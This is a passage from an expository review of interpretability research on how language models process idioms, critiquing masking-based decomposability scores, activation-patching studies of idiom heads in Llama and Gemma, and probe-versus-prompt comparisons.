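Verb phrases matter most here because the hypothesis is mainly about idioms like "pop the question", and for these there is no sign of a relationship between score and flexibility. Mi et al. call this a clear challenge to the hypothesis, which it would be if the scores measured decomposability well. But suppose decomposability and flexibility correlated at 0.5, and the score correlated with decomposability at only 0.24. If the score's errors were unrelated to flexibility, the expected correlation between score and flexibility would be 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.12, which would be hard to distinguish from zero in a sample of this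 size.

Only prepositional idioms such as "off the hook" showed a significant relationship. Mi et al. attribute it to the rigidity of these idioms, which have no verb to put in the passive. That would explain why the whole group has low flexibility, but not why the idioms with higher scores are more rigid than the others. Length might explain this if longer prepositional idioms vary less, because length also raises the summed score.

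In the cased version of BERT-large, more frequent idioms had lower decomposability scores (coefficient −0.29, p < .001), as they do in human ratings. The effect wasn't significant in any other model, including the uncased version that best matched the ratings. Mi and colleagues suggest that frequent idioms are stored as wholes. Another possibility is that BERT can predict the missing word of a familiar idiom from the rest, so masking it changes little. This explanation has limited support, because how well BERT could predict an idiom's last word had no significant effect on the score (p = 0.15), but it may still be right, since the test didn't cover the other words.

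### Idiom learning during training

To follow idioms as a model learns them, Mi and colleagues turned to OLMo-2 and OLMo-3, left-to-right models with 7 billion parameters. They took 100 checkpoints of each, which are copies saved during training, and measured the cosine between each idiom sentence and its gloss. A regression then predicted this cosine from the number of training steps and three properties of the idiom:

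- **Frequency:** how often the idiom occurs in the model's training data. The search tool finds only exact strings, so "break somebody's heart" required 56 searches to cover its variants.
- **Surprisal:** −log₂ P(token | preceding tokens), which is high when a token is unexpected.
- **Decomposability:** the score from the BERT setting that best matched human ratings.

The regression also included an interaction between each property and the number of training steps, which shows how the property's effect changes during training. All predictors are measured in standard deviations. The frequency effect in the table is calculated from its published standard error and z-value.

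| Property | Effect on cosine at the average step | Interaction with steps | Effect one standard deviation later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0.0085 | −0.0008 | 0.0077 |
| Surprisal | −0.0065 | −0.0007 | −0.0072 |
| Decomposability | 0.0099 | −0.0010 | 0.0089 |

Mi et al. take the three negative interactions to mean that all three effects fade as training goes on. This is right for frequency and decomposability, but the effect of surprisal is negative, so a negative interaction makes it stronger. Mi et al. also conclude that surprisal and decomposability explain how idiom representations settle, while frequency adds little. But in the table, frequency has a larger effect than surprisal and a slightly larger interaction.

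Decomposability has the largest interaction, but one standard deviation of training changes its effect by only 0.001, while the cosines are around 0.96 in the middle layers. The interactions are highly significant (z from −22 to −36) largely because there is so much data. With 527 sentences, 33 layers and 200 checkpoints, the regression would have about 3.5 million rows. These rows are repeated measurements of the same sentences, which the study's standard errors don't account for. Grouping the rows by idiom would estimate the uncertainty more realistically.

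The cosine is also a doubtful measure of learning. An idiom sentence and its gloss share most of their words, and a model's vectors can become more or less crowded together during training, so the cosine can rise or fall without the model learning anything about the idiom. Comparing each sentence with a wrong gloss at every checkpoint would help to separate these changes from learning about the idiom.

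Another difficulty is that the decomposability scores come from BERT, while the cosines come from OLMo. Mi and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that their measure needs a model that can use the words on both sides of the mask. They liken the BERT scores to human ratings, which researchers also use as fixed predictors of what a model does. But the scores match human ratings poorly, and there is no evidence that OLMo divides up idioms' meanings as BERT does. The BERT score and the OLMo cosine also rely on the same sentence and gloss, so they could correlate because of a property of that pair, such as its length or a clumsy gloss.

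### Controls for the loss of a word

In the worked example, masking "of" in "rule of thumb" changed the similarity almost exactly as much as masking "thumb". In "food for thought", masking "for" had a larger effect than masking "food". The word "of" seems unlikely to carry any part of the meaning "general principle", so much of the change probably comes from disturbing the sentence, whatever the missing word means.

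Masking other words in the sentence is an imperfect control. Those words also occur in the gloss sentence, so hiding one would tend to lower the similarity between the two sentences anyway. A better control would measure how much masking "thumb" changes the sentence's similarity to an unrelated sentence. If that change is as large as the change for the gloss, it has nothing to do with the meaning of "rule of thumb".

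Literal phrases would provide another check. Both words in "economic aid", paraphrased as "financial assistance", contribute to its meaning, so phrases like it should score near the top of the scale. If they score no higher than "kick the bucket", the measure isn't detecting whether words contribute to a phrase's meaning.

Even a change specific to the gloss could be misleading, because a model may need all of an idiom's words to recognise it. With "bucket" masked, "kick the bucket" could as easily be "kick the ball" or "kick the habit", so the figurative meaning may disappear even though "bucket" carried no part of it. Human judgments point to a similar effect. In *Speakers' assumptions about the lexical flexibility of idioms*, Gibbs, Nayak and colleagues (1989) replaced words in idioms with synonyms and asked people to rate how well the original meaning survived, from 1 to 7. Replacing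 the noun lowered the average from 5.44 to 4.10 for decomposable idioms, and from 5.35 to 3.20 for non-decomposable ones such as "kick the bucket". This test isn't equivalent to masking, because a synonym preserves some of what the word contributes. But the disruption was larger in the idioms whose words contribute least, whereas in the masking score a large disruption counts as a sign of decomposability.

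BERT's vectors may contain enough information to separate these effects. In *Finding BERT's Idiomatic Key*, Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher (2021) combined masking with a probe to find where in a sentence BERT gets its information about idiomatic usage. Most of it came from the idiom itself and some from the surrounding words. They also found that BERT can distinguish the disruption caused by missing words from the incongruity of an idiom in its context. The masking score can't separate the two because it reduces every change in the vector to a single difference in similarity.

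## Intervening on hidden states to find idiom meaning

Researchers can also change some of a model's hidden states partway through its computation, without masking any words in the sentence, and see how the result changes. Such experiments on two small left-to-right models suggest that an idiom's figurative meaning emerges in roughly the first quarter of the layers. Earlier studies had disagreed about where it emerges, partly because some only took measurements and did not intervene.

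### Late layers or early layers

In *How Are Idioms Processed Inside Transformer Language Models?*, Tian, James and Son (2023) tested BERT, multilingual BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. For each of 838 English idioms, they wrote a sentence containing it ("I'm feeling under the weather today") and a plain version ("I'm feeling unwell today"). They ranked all the plain sentences by their similarity to each idiom sentence. The correct one ranked highest at layer 10 of 12 in BERT, layer 9 of 12 in multilingual BERT and layer 5 of 6 in DistilBERT. They concluded that deeper layers capture the meaning of idioms.

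The ranking is weak evidence for this, because the correct plain sentence often shares words with the idiom sentence, such as "I'm feeling" and "today". Tian and colleagues joined each sentence's token vectors end to end instead of averaging them, so the similarity depended on whether matching words were in the same position. In the example, "today" comes two places later in the idiom sentence than in the plain one. They also found that words in idioms receive less attention from the rest of the sentence than the same words in literal sentences, which agrees with research on translation models.

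In *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022) reached the opposite conclusion about layers. They collected 814 idioms whose last word is hard to guess without knowing the idiom, such as "make a mountain out of a molehill", and asked models to supply that word. The medium-sized GPT-2 got 364 right. To follow how a prediction formed, they converted each layer's hidden state into probabilities for the next word, as if the model had stopped at that layer.

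For idioms that a model had learned, the right word rose to near the top of the model's ranked predictions in the lower layers, while its probability stayed close to zero. Its probability then climbed steeply in the upper layers, to more than 0.6. For ordinary Wikipedia text, the right word's probability reached only about 0.2, and the two stages were less distinct.

Haviv and colleagues then intervened on the feed-forward networks. Each network's output is a sum of thousands of small updates, and they set all but the ten largest to zero, in up to three neighbouring layers at a time. In the medium GPT-2, doing this to the first layer changed the prediction for each of 100 known idioms. The effect fell sharply over the first ten layers, and changes to the upper layers rarely altered the predicted word.

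This is better evidence about what the model uses, but it concerns the idiom's wording rather than its meaning. A model can learn that "molehill" follows "make a mountain out of a" without learning that the phrase is about exaggeration. The intervention also wasn't tested on ordinary text for comparison, so the early layers may be just as necessary for predicting any word.

### Why intervene?

A measurement can show that a hidden state contains some information without showing that the model uses it. In *Do LLMs differentiate linguistic traits internally?*, Bollepally, Muralee and colleagues (2026) trained probes to separate 20 idiomatic sentences from 20 conventional ones. In Llama 3.2 1B, accuracy peaked at 97.5% in layers 12 to 16. In Gemma 3 1B, it peaked at 85% in layer 0, before any attention is applied, so the probe must have relied on differences in vocabulary, which it could do even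 if the model understood none of the idioms.

If changing a hidden state changes the model's output, the model must have been using something in that state. Researchers commonly make this change in three ways.

A knockout removes a component's contribution to test whether the model needs that component. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists several replacements for the missing activity, including zeros, an average and the activity from another input. An average usually disturbs the model less than zeros do, but either can produce a state that would never occur in normal use.

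Activation patching replaces part of a model's activity with activity saved from a different input (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher saves a hidden state from the Eiffel Tower sentence, inserts it at the same layer and position in the Colosseum sentence, and lets the model continue. If the answer moves towards "Paris", the saved state contained enough information to distinguish the two landmarks.

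Path patching is more selective. It replaces only what one component passes to another and leaves the first component's effect on everything else unchanged. This can show the route information takes through the model.

### Ambiguous idioms in Llama

*Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (Oh, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied knockouts and activation patching to 245 idioms whose literal meaning people had rated as plausible. Its main model was Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, numbered from 0.

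Each idiom appears in a sentence that stops before the context shows whether the idiom is figurative or literal, such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so". Continuations like "old" and "sick" suggest that the model represents the idiom as dying, while "angry" and "mad" suggest an actual kick.

A sentence like this has many reasonable endings, so they built a set of figurative words and a set of literal words for each idiom:

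1. Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model, wrote a figurative paraphrase ("He would die because he was so") and a literal one ("He would kick the container because he was so").
2. The researchers gave both paraphrases to the large model and recorded its score for every possible next token.
3. They subtracted the scores after the literal paraphrase from the scores after the figurative one.
4. The 20 tokens with the highest differences became the figurative set, and the 20 with the lowest became the literal set.

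The figurative score F is the total probability that the model under test gives to the figurative set, and the literal score L is the total for the literal set. The effect of an intervention is

ΔF = F after − F before

with ΔL defined in the same way.

Oh and colleagues knocked out the attention or the feed-forward network in one layer at a time, replacing its output at the idiom's tokens with the average over all the idiom sentences. Knocking out attention in layer 1 had the clearest effect, lowering F by 0.30 and raising L by 0.16. Knocking out the early feed-forward networks had a similar effect. From layer 4 onwards, neither kind of knockout made much difference.

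The rise in L is important because general damage to the model would probably have lowered both scores. Knockouts in layer 1 also harmed the paraphrases significantly less than they harmed the idioms, so this layer seems to do something that idioms particularly need. Knocking out the feed-forward network in layer 0 had a large effect on all the sentences. This supports the doubt about Haviv and colleagues' first-layer result, since very early processing may matter for any text.

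### Attention heads and a weak control

Each layer's attention has several heads that work in parallel, and each head weights the earlier tokens differently. Llama 3.2 1B has 512 heads. Oh and colleagues disabled them one at a time and picked the 20 whose removal most consistently lowered F and raised L. They call these idiomatic heads.

They then tried the reverse experiment. They saved the activity of these heads and the early feed-forward networks while the model read an idiom, and inserted it while the model read the literal paraphrase. If these components carry the idiom's meaning, the model should now follow "kick the container" with words that fit dying.

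| Components patched into the literal sentence | Average ΔF (standard deviation) | Average ΔL (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Idiom components | +0.17 (0.49) | −0.29 (0.58) |
| Random components | −0.008 (0.09) | −0.005 (0.11) |

With 245 idioms, chance is very unlikely to produce averages this far from zero. But the standard deviations are so large that, if the changes followed a bell curve, F would have moved in the wrong direction for about 36% of the idioms and L for about 31%. The components are important on average, but they don't reliably turn on an idiom's figurative meaning.

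Of the 20 idiomatic heads, 18 are in layers 0 to 3, but 16 of the 20 random heads are in layer 4 or later, where even knocking out a whole layer's attention had little effect. This makes the comparison with random components less convincing, because knocking out those 16 heads would probably have made little difference whatever they specialise in. Random heads from the same layers as the idiomatic ones would have been a fairer control. Oh and colleagues also appear to have chosen and tested the heads on the same idioms, which tends to exaggerate the effect.

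Patching early components has another drawback. In the first layers, a token's activity still largely reflects which word it is, so inserting the activity for "bucket" is similar to putting the word back in the sentence. The result shows that these components carry enough information to evoke the idiom, but it is weaker evidence that they have already turned "kick the bucket" into "die".

### Two routes to the next word

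To see what happens after the early layers, Oh and colleagues examined Llama's hidden states at the word "because", which comes straight after the idiom. They compared each idiom's neighbours in those states with the neighbours of its literal and figurative paraphrases in a text-embedding model. After layer 4, the idioms' neighbours matched those of the figurative paraphrases better than those of the literal ones. This method compares only lists of neighbours, so the general crowding of Llama's vectors shouldn't affect it much.

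They then patched in hidden states from the paraphrases in two ways. One replaced the state at "because". The other replaced the states at the idiom but restored the original state at "because", so the change could reach the next word only by bypassing that position. The table gives the largest effects at any layer.

| Position patched | Source of the new state | ΔF | ΔL |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Because" | Figurative paraphrase | +0.17 | −0.09 |
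| "Because" | Literal paraphrase | −0.10 | +0.13 |
| Idiom, with "because" restored | Figurative paraphrase | +0.20 | −0.25 |
| Idiom, with "because" restored | Literal paraphrase | −0.10 | +0.10 |

The effects at "because" came mostly in layers 4 to 10. Oh and colleagues conclude that the route through "because" mainly carries the figurative meaning, while a direct route from the idiom to the end of the sentence mainly carries the literal one. Their best evidence for the direct route is in the third row, where replacing the idiom's states with figurative ones lowered L by 0.25, but replacing them with literal ones lowered F by only 0.10. This suggests that the direct route carried more literal than figurative information.

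The division is less sharp than this suggests. The third row also has the largest rise in F, which shows that the direct route can carry figurative information when that information is present. F can't fall far if it starts low, so the two falls are comparable only if F and L had similar starting values. The direct route may also be less direct than its name implies, because information could pass through "he" and "was", which come between "because" and the final "so". The experiment gives good evidence that both readings remain available after the early layers, but only moderate evidence that each has its own route.

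### What earlier context changes

An earlier sentence can establish an idiom's meaning before the model reaches it. Oh and colleagues generated contexts such as "His breath rattled after every step", which points to death, and "The vending machine ate his coins", which points to a literal kick. They kept only the cases in which the context shifted the model's predictions toward the intended meaning, so the results apply only to contexts that had this effect.

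| Context | Component knocked out | Largest fall in F | Largest rise in L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative | Feed-forward network | −0.62 | +0.66 |
| Figurative | Attention | −0.33 | +0.48 |
| Literal | Feed-forward network | −0.33 | +0.09 |
| Literal | Attention | −0.32 | +0.16 |

These effects all come from early layers. Knocking out early components lowered F even after the sentence about the vending machine, so the model was still retrieving some of the figurative meaning. With a literal context, knocking out attention in later layers (3 to 7) instead raised F and lowered L, which suggests that these layers use the context to correct the reading.

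Another experiment tested this by changing the information available to the idiom's tokens. For each token, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value. A token attends most to the earlier tokens whose keys best match its query, and the head passes their values to it. Oh and colleagues kept the idiom's queries but swapped in keys and values from the sentence with the opposite context. The interpretation moved towards the new context, mainly when they made the swap in layers 2 to 6. With a figurative context, the swap already had an effect in layer 0, so the model starts using the context before it has retrieved the figurative meaning.

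Some of these changes are puzzlingly large. If L is a total probability, an average rise of 0.66 means that 20 words chosen by another model ended up with at least 66% of the probability on average. That seems too much for a sentence ending in "because he was so", which could continue in many other ways. The published values may be on another scale, such as proportional change, so their directions are more reliable than their sizes.

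### Tracing "a piece of cake"

In *Anatomy of an Idiom*, Andrew Gomes looked for the connections that build an idiom's meaning in Gemma 2 2B, a model with 26 layers. The experiment's target was the similarity between "That was a piece of cake" and "That was easy" at the last token, rather than the model's next-word predictions.

The idiom's lead over altered versions such as "a slice of cake" (about 0.6 against 0.45 at layer 4) didn't grow much in later layers. Gomes therefore took layer 4 as the point where the model had recognised the idiom and searched for the connections responsible:

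1. Run the model on the idiom sentence.
2. Starting at layer 4 and working back towards the input, take one connection between two components and replace what it carries with what it carried in an altered sentence.
3. If the similarity to "That was easy" changes by less than a small threshold, such as 0.005, leave the replacement in place. Otherwise, restore the connection and keep it as part of the circuit.
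4. Continue until every connection has had its turn.
5. Repeat the search with other altered sentences ("chunk of cake", "piece of pie", "piece of cupcake") and merge the results.

The replacement words have to be close in literal meaning to the originals. Swapping "cake" for an unrelated word would disturb so many connections that almost all of them would seem relevant.

In the circuit for "a piece of cake", the links between words were all in layers 0 to 2, but the idiom didn't begin to pull ahead of the altered versions until layer 3. Gomes suggests that attention first gathers the information and adds it to the last word's hidden state, and later processing then turns it into the figurative meaning. The search covered only links between words and never replaced the feed-forward networks, so it can show how information about "piece" reaches "cake", but not how the combination comes to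 mean "easy".

Nearly all the activity was on the idiom's last word. In the circuits for eight idioms, only one attention head acted on an earlier word, the "of" in "a piece of cake". Activity on the last word makes sense in a left-to-right model, because "a piece of" could just as easily lead to "advice" or "paper".

### Shared heads without a shared direction

Some heads appeared in several circuits. The table shows how much the similarity to the idiom's meaning fell when Gomes patched each of the four most prominent heads. A dash means the head had no effect above 0.01.

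| Idiom | Layer 1, head 2 | Layer 1, head 3 | Layer 1, head 5 | Layer 2, head 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kicked the bucket | – | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| A piece of cake | – | – | 0.15 | – |
| Hit the sack | – | 0.02 | – | 0.15 |
| Rocket science | 0.03 | – | 0.02 | – |
| Missed the boat | 0.03 | – | – | 0.09 |
| Pulling your leg | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | 0.11 |
| Under the weather | 0.16 | – | – | 0.14 |
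| Faced the music | – | 0.09 | – | 0.09 |

Some of these effects are large. For "a piece of cake", patching head 5 in layer 1 lowered the similarity by 0.15, which is about how much higher the idiom scored than the altered versions.

Gomes calls these Idiom Heads, but the name may be too specific. Head 0 in layer 2 matters for six idioms, and in all six a verb or preposition comes before "the" or "your" and a noun. The two idioms it doesn't affect, "a piece of cake" and "rocket science", have a different structure. The head might link any noun to the verb or preposition before it, even in literal phrases like "kicked the ball". Testing literal phrases with this structure would help settle the question.

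Gomes compared the head's queries and keys for four idioms to test whether it detects idioms in general. If idiom words shared a direction, "bucket" would match "hit" or "missed" nearly as well as it matches "kicked". The table gives the dot product of each noun's query and each verb's key, where a higher number means more attention.

| | Kicked | Hit | Missed | Faced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bucket | 72 | 50 | 10 | 22 |
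| Sack | 14 | 81 | 25 | 44 |
| Boat | 18 | 6 | 70 | 8 |
| Music | 8 | 40 | 0 | 81 |

The correct pairs average 76 and the others about 20, so the head seems to match particular words. Near-synonyms can also match well. When Gomes replaced "bucket" with "buckets" or "pail", the average match with "kicked" was still 66, but replacing "kicked" with "booted" or "punched" lowered the match with "bucket" to 28.

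Function words can affect these matches too. Changing "the" in "kicked the bucket" to "a" or "this" altered the queries at "bucket" in two of the heads, both of which attend strongly to "kicked". Gomes calls this augmented reception, meaning that early processing of an idiom's words makes them more receptive to one another in later layers. This is one way a model could be sensitive to an idiom's exact form.

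The lack of a common direction in one head's queries and keys doesn't rule out a common signal elsewhere. Queries and keys determine which tokens a head attends to, but the hidden state itself could contain a shared signal that a phrase is figurative. Research on related kinds of language has found signals like this.

Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026), in *The Geometry of Metaphor*, studied short metaphors such as "The wit is dry" in seven models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They looked for a small part of the hidden state that, when swapped between literal and metaphorical sentences, would change the model's answer about which kind it was given. The swap changed the answer in 64% to 84% of new examples, depending on the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, a swap trained on eight kinds of metaphor together worked better than swaps trained on one kind. For metaphors of depth, it changed 91% of the answers,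 compared with 34% for the swap trained only on depth metaphors.

In *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens*, Ghosh and Jiang (2026) found a single direction in the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B that separates concrete nouns, such as "apple", from abstract ones, such as "justice". They used it to score the concreteness of nouns in literal phrases and idioms, and the literal use scored higher in about 95% of pairs of one literal and one idiomatic use. When they added the direction to the model's hidden states, the model rewrote 71 out of 100 figurative sentences in literal language, compared with 42 without it.

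These results are compatible with Gomes's. A model could have a general signal that "bucket" doesn't refer to a physical object here, and separate information that "kick the bucket" means to die. The general signal alone would help the model detect an idiom but not understand it. Li and colleagues also removed idioms from one of their datasets and asked the models directly about metaphor, so the part of the hidden state they found may partly reflect the task of naming the category.

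### Comparing the two experiments

Both experiments point to early layers (0 to 3 of 16 in Llama 3.2 1B, and 0 to 5 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B), and both found a fairly small number of influential heads. The agreement is more convincing because the methods differ so much. Oh and colleagues measured which words the model would predict next, while Gomes measured closeness to a plain statement of the idiom's meaning.

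Part of the agreement comes from the methods, though. Gomes searched for connections only up to layer 4 or 5, so heads in later layers could not have appeared in the circuits. In Llama, knockouts in later layers had little effect at the idiom's words, but patches in later layers at "because" did change the predictions. The relevant information had probably moved to the words after the idiom by those layers.

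This may help explain why Tian and colleagues found the closest match between idioms and their meanings in late layers, and why the probes that Bollepally and colleagues trained on the same Llama model worked best there. Both studies used information from the whole sentence. A meaning that emerges in early layers at the last word of an idiom can spread to other words and become easier to detect in later layers. The difference between models may also matter, since BERT also uses the words that come after a given word.

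The experiments differ slightly on where the figurative meaning appears. In Gemma it emerges at the idiom's last word, while in Llama the figurative reading overtakes the literal one at the word after the idiom. Both could be true of the same model, because Gomes didn't measure how close "a piece of cake" was to a literal meaning. The hidden state at the last word might represent both readings, and the state at the next word might favour the figurative one. If so, a score computed from the idiom's own words could miss part of how the model interprets it.

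Neither search is certain to find every important component. If two heads do the same job, knocking out either one alone may have no effect because the other still works. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates, for an idealised case, how much a search can miss by changing one site at a time. A cubic formula with two inputs has ten terms, and the three that involve both inputs (30%) are undetectable this way. With five inputs, the share is 71.4%. Gomes's method is less prone to this problem because it leaves earlier replacements in place. Once one of two interchangeable heads has been replaced, replacing the other will cause a noticeable drop. Oh and colleagues restored each head before testing the next, so they may have missed heads that do the same job.

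### Doubts about the word sets and the cosine target

The generated word sets don't always capture the intended meanings. For "They were up the creek because they were a", the figurative set includes "mess" and "threat", which suggest trouble, but also "new", "long" and "tiny". For "They let him off the hook", the literal paraphrase is the implausible "They removed him from fishing tackle". Errors like these probably make the effects look smaller, because words unrelated to either meaning add noise to both scores. They would matter more in a study of a single idiom. Sorting the endings into two sets also ignores that some idioms have several figurative senses, as Oh and colleagues acknowledge.

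Gomes's cosine target has a different weakness. A rise in similarity to "That was easy" could mean that the model represents the meaning of "a piece of cake", or only that its representation has shifted from a physical object towards adjectives in general. Comparing the idiom with "That was funny" and "That was purple" would help distinguish these. If the similarity rose just as much for those sentences, the circuit would be detecting that the phrase is figurative without supplying its meaning. The next-word test is better here because "old" and "sick" fit dying in particular.

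### Small models and familiar idioms

The main models have one and two billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Oh and colleagues found the same general pattern in Llama 3.1 8B and in Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, but nobody has shown that it holds in the much larger models that most people use.

The idioms are also mostly familiar, and Gomes traced only those the model recognised, so the conclusion is limited to idioms it has probably memorised. *Memorization or Reasoning?* (2025) found that models understand memorised idioms notably better than others. A model may have to work out the meaning of an unfamiliar idiom from the rest of the text, which could involve different layers and heads.

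Both experiments used only English, and a model that handles English idioms well may do poorly with idioms in other languages. *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues, 2026) gave models four possible meanings for each idiom. On figurative uses, Llama 3.1 8B chose the correct meaning 82% of the time in Chinese, Japanese and Russian, but only 29% of the time in Indonesian, Vietnamese and Emirati Arabic, where guessing would give 25%. Searching for idiom heads with idioms from the second group of languages would mostly show how the model processes phrases whose meanings it hasn't learned.

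Almheiri and colleagues also tried to improve the answers by adding a direction to the hidden states, taken from the difference between prompts that call for reasoning and prompts that call for recall. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, the average gains for each group of languages ranged from 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points, even though they picked the best layer separately for each language and task. They were steering a general balance between recall and reasoning, so the small gains aren't evidence against the idiom heads. A direct test would be to strengthen or weaken those heads in the same models and check whether the answers about idioms change.

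## Whether the scores match what models do with idioms

If a compositionality score reflects how a model handles a phrase, it should help predict the model's behaviour. A model whose vector for "gravy train" is close to the sum of its vectors for "gravy" and "train" should mistranslate the phrase or choose the wrong meaning for it. Studies that examine both hidden states and behaviour often find a mismatch between them, but flaws in the tests explain some of it.

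### Translating idioms word for word

A translation system has to use one reading of an idiom. *Can Transformer be Too Compositional?* (Dankers, Lucas and Titov, 2022) studied seven transformers that translate English into Dutch, German, Swedish, Danish, French, Italian or Spanish. Each has an encoder, which processes the English sentence, and a decoder, which produces the translation. The study used about 37,000 sentences containing 1,482 idioms, taken from MAGPIE, a large collection of English idioms in context with labels for figurative and literal uses.

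MAGPIE has no translations to compare against, so the researchers labelled the models' translations automatically. They counted a translation as word for word if it contained a literal translation of one of the idiom's main words, usually a noun, and as a paraphrase otherwise. By this measure, the models translated 76% to 82% of figurative uses word for word, depending on the language, and 91% to 95% of literal uses.

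The first range isn't an error rate, because some word-for-word translations are correct, such as German "Hand in Hand" for "hand in hand", and a paraphrase can be wrong. The labels are also imperfect. A native or near-native speaker of each language checked a sample and agreed with 75% to 88% of the paraphrase labels for figurative idioms. Still, the models treated most figurative idioms much as they treated literal phrases.

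Dankers and colleagues then compared figurative idioms that the models paraphrased with literal uses that the models translated word for word. In the paraphrased idioms, the encoder's attention was stronger between the idiom's own words and weaker from those words to the context. The decoder attended less to the idiom's nouns and more to the end-of-sentence token, which suggests that it took little information from the English words. The nouns' hidden states also changed more from one layer to the next.

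To check that the attention patterns mattered, the researchers stopped other tokens from attending to one noun in the idiom. This changed the hidden states of the idiom's remaining words most when the idiom was figurative. Blocking attention to a noun in the context instead affected figurative idioms less than literal ones. The attention results also held for idioms that occur in both senses, so they don't just reflect differences between expressions.

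These are differences between groups of sentences, so the researchers also intervened. They trained a linear classifier to tell the hidden states of idioms that a model would paraphrase from those of idioms that it would translate word for word. They then removed the direction that the classifier relied on:

h′ = h − (h · w)w

where h is a hidden state and w is the classifier's direction, scaled to length 1. They repeated this with 50 classifiers, each trained on what the earlier ones had left behind, and ran the translation again.

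After the intervention, an average of 27% to 40% of an idiom's paraphrases became word-for-word translations. For example, the Dutch model had translated "we don't see eye to eye" as the Dutch for "we don't agree", but now produced roughly "we see no eye against eye". However, removing information about word frequency in the same way also made 27% to 34% of paraphrases literal. The two interventions worked equally often in German and Swedish, and the largest gap was ten percentage points, in Spanish. The models' figurative translations were fragile enough that much of the effect may come from disturbing the hidden states at all.

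### Adjectives, nouns and constant answers

*Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, by Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, makes a similar comparison in four families of language models. Each family has a base model, a version with further training to follow instructions, and a larger base model. The study uses three tasks:

- **AddOne** asks whether one sentence follows from another when they differ by an adjective. Someone who set a new record set a record, but the arrest of an alleged thief may not be the arrest of a thief.
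- **PLANE** asks whether an adjective carries over to a broader category. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant isn't a small animal.
- **CompComb** has 45 sets of words such as "coat", "trenchcoat" and "turncoat", and asks which of the two compounds is closer in meaning to the noun.

The researchers prompted the models for answers and also examined their hidden states at every fifth layer. For AddOne and PLANE, they trained linear probes to predict the right answer. For CompComb, they checked whether the vector for "coat" had a higher cosine similarity with "trenchcoat" than with "turncoat". The hidden states scored above the study's random baseline throughout, but the prompted answers varied widely. In the table, AddOne and PLANE scores are weighted F1, and CompComb scores are accuracy.

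| Model | AddOne | PLANE | CompComb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 77.97 | 36.70 | 66.67 |
| Llama 2 7B, instruction-tuned | 18.01 | 33.73 | 72.59 |
| Llama 2 13B | 78.49 | 35.35 | 45.93 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 78.49 | 33.33 | 95.56 |
| CodeLlama 7B, instruction-tuned | 75.36 | 42.67 | 71.11 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 54.92 | 33.33 | 93.33 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 77.58 | 33.33 | 77.04 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, instruction-tuned | 20.87 | 34.57 | 73.34 |
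| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 12.62 | 38.14 | 71.11 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 78.49 | 33.33 | 77.04 |
| Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | 29.61 | 33.33 | 73.33 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 59.76 | 36.84 | 45.19 |

Dhar and colleagues conclude that the models encode compositional information reliably but often fail to turn it into correct answers. The repeated numbers suggest a simpler explanation for many of the scores. F1 combines how many of a model's "yes" answers are right with how many of the true "yes" cases it finds, and weighted F1 averages this over both labels according to how common they are. If a share p of the examples have one label and a model always gives that label, its weighted F1 is

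2p² / (1 + p)

A model that always gives the same answer would score 33.33% on a test set split evenly between the labels. Five of the twelve models have exactly this score on PLANE. On AddOne, a constant answer would score 78.49% if 330 of 387 examples had the same label, and the dataset's validation set has 387 examples. The study doesn't give the label counts, so this is an inference, but three models score exactly 78.49% and none scores higher.

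A model that always gave the rarer label on such a set would score only 3.8%. The fall from 78 to 18 in Llama 2 7B may therefore mean that instruction tuning changed the model's usual answer from the common label to the rare one. If so, neither score is much evidence of whether the model can work out how an adjective affects a noun's meaning.

The imbalance would also make the probes' success on AddOne less impressive. A probe that had learned only which label was more common would score 78.49%, well above the score of about 57% from guessing by coin flip. A probe would need to exceed 78.49% to show that the hidden states contain anything useful for the task.

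CompComb is closer to a test of idioms, but it is very small. Its two lowest scores, 45.19% and 45.93%, are near the 50% expected from guessing. If the options were always in the same order in the prompt, a model's preference for the first one could also shift the scores. The cosine test may favour whichever compound the tokenizer splits at "coat", much as spelling affected BERT's transparency scores.

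### Information that a model contains but doesn't use

Even a probe that clearly beat a constant answer wouldn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Suppose a hidden state had two coordinates, the first recording whether a phrase is figurative and the second determining the next word. A probe could identify every figurative phrase from the first coordinate, but changing that coordinate wouldn't affect the model's output, because later layers use only the second. Real hidden states have thousands of coordinates, and researchers train the probe to find the useful combination, whereas the model has only the connections it learned for predicting text.

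A probe can also succeed by finding something that merely correlates with the label. McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know More Than They Say*, tested Llama 3 models on passages from Augustine's sermons that repeat a pattern of wording. The task was to rank the passages parallel to a given passage above others. Probes scored 0.93, where 1 is a perfect ranking, but two of the models scored only 0.17 and 0.18 when prompted to rank the passages.

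The probes may have outscored the prompts by picking up traces of position in the hidden states, so the gap may not reflect a large amount of unused knowledge. Parallel passages tend to be close together in a sermon, and a baseline that used only distance scored 0.98, higher than the probe. The prompted models couldn't use this clue, because the prompts presented the candidates in random order to remove it. In the study's other task, matching stories with similar plots, probes and prompts both scored about 0.35 in the Llama models.

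Prompting can underestimate a model, for example because the answer format is unfamiliar or the model has a strong default answer. A gap between probe and prompt results could therefore come from either the probe or the prompt. Interventions such as those of Oh and colleagues test more directly whether a model uses the information a probe finds.

### Telling literal from figurative uses

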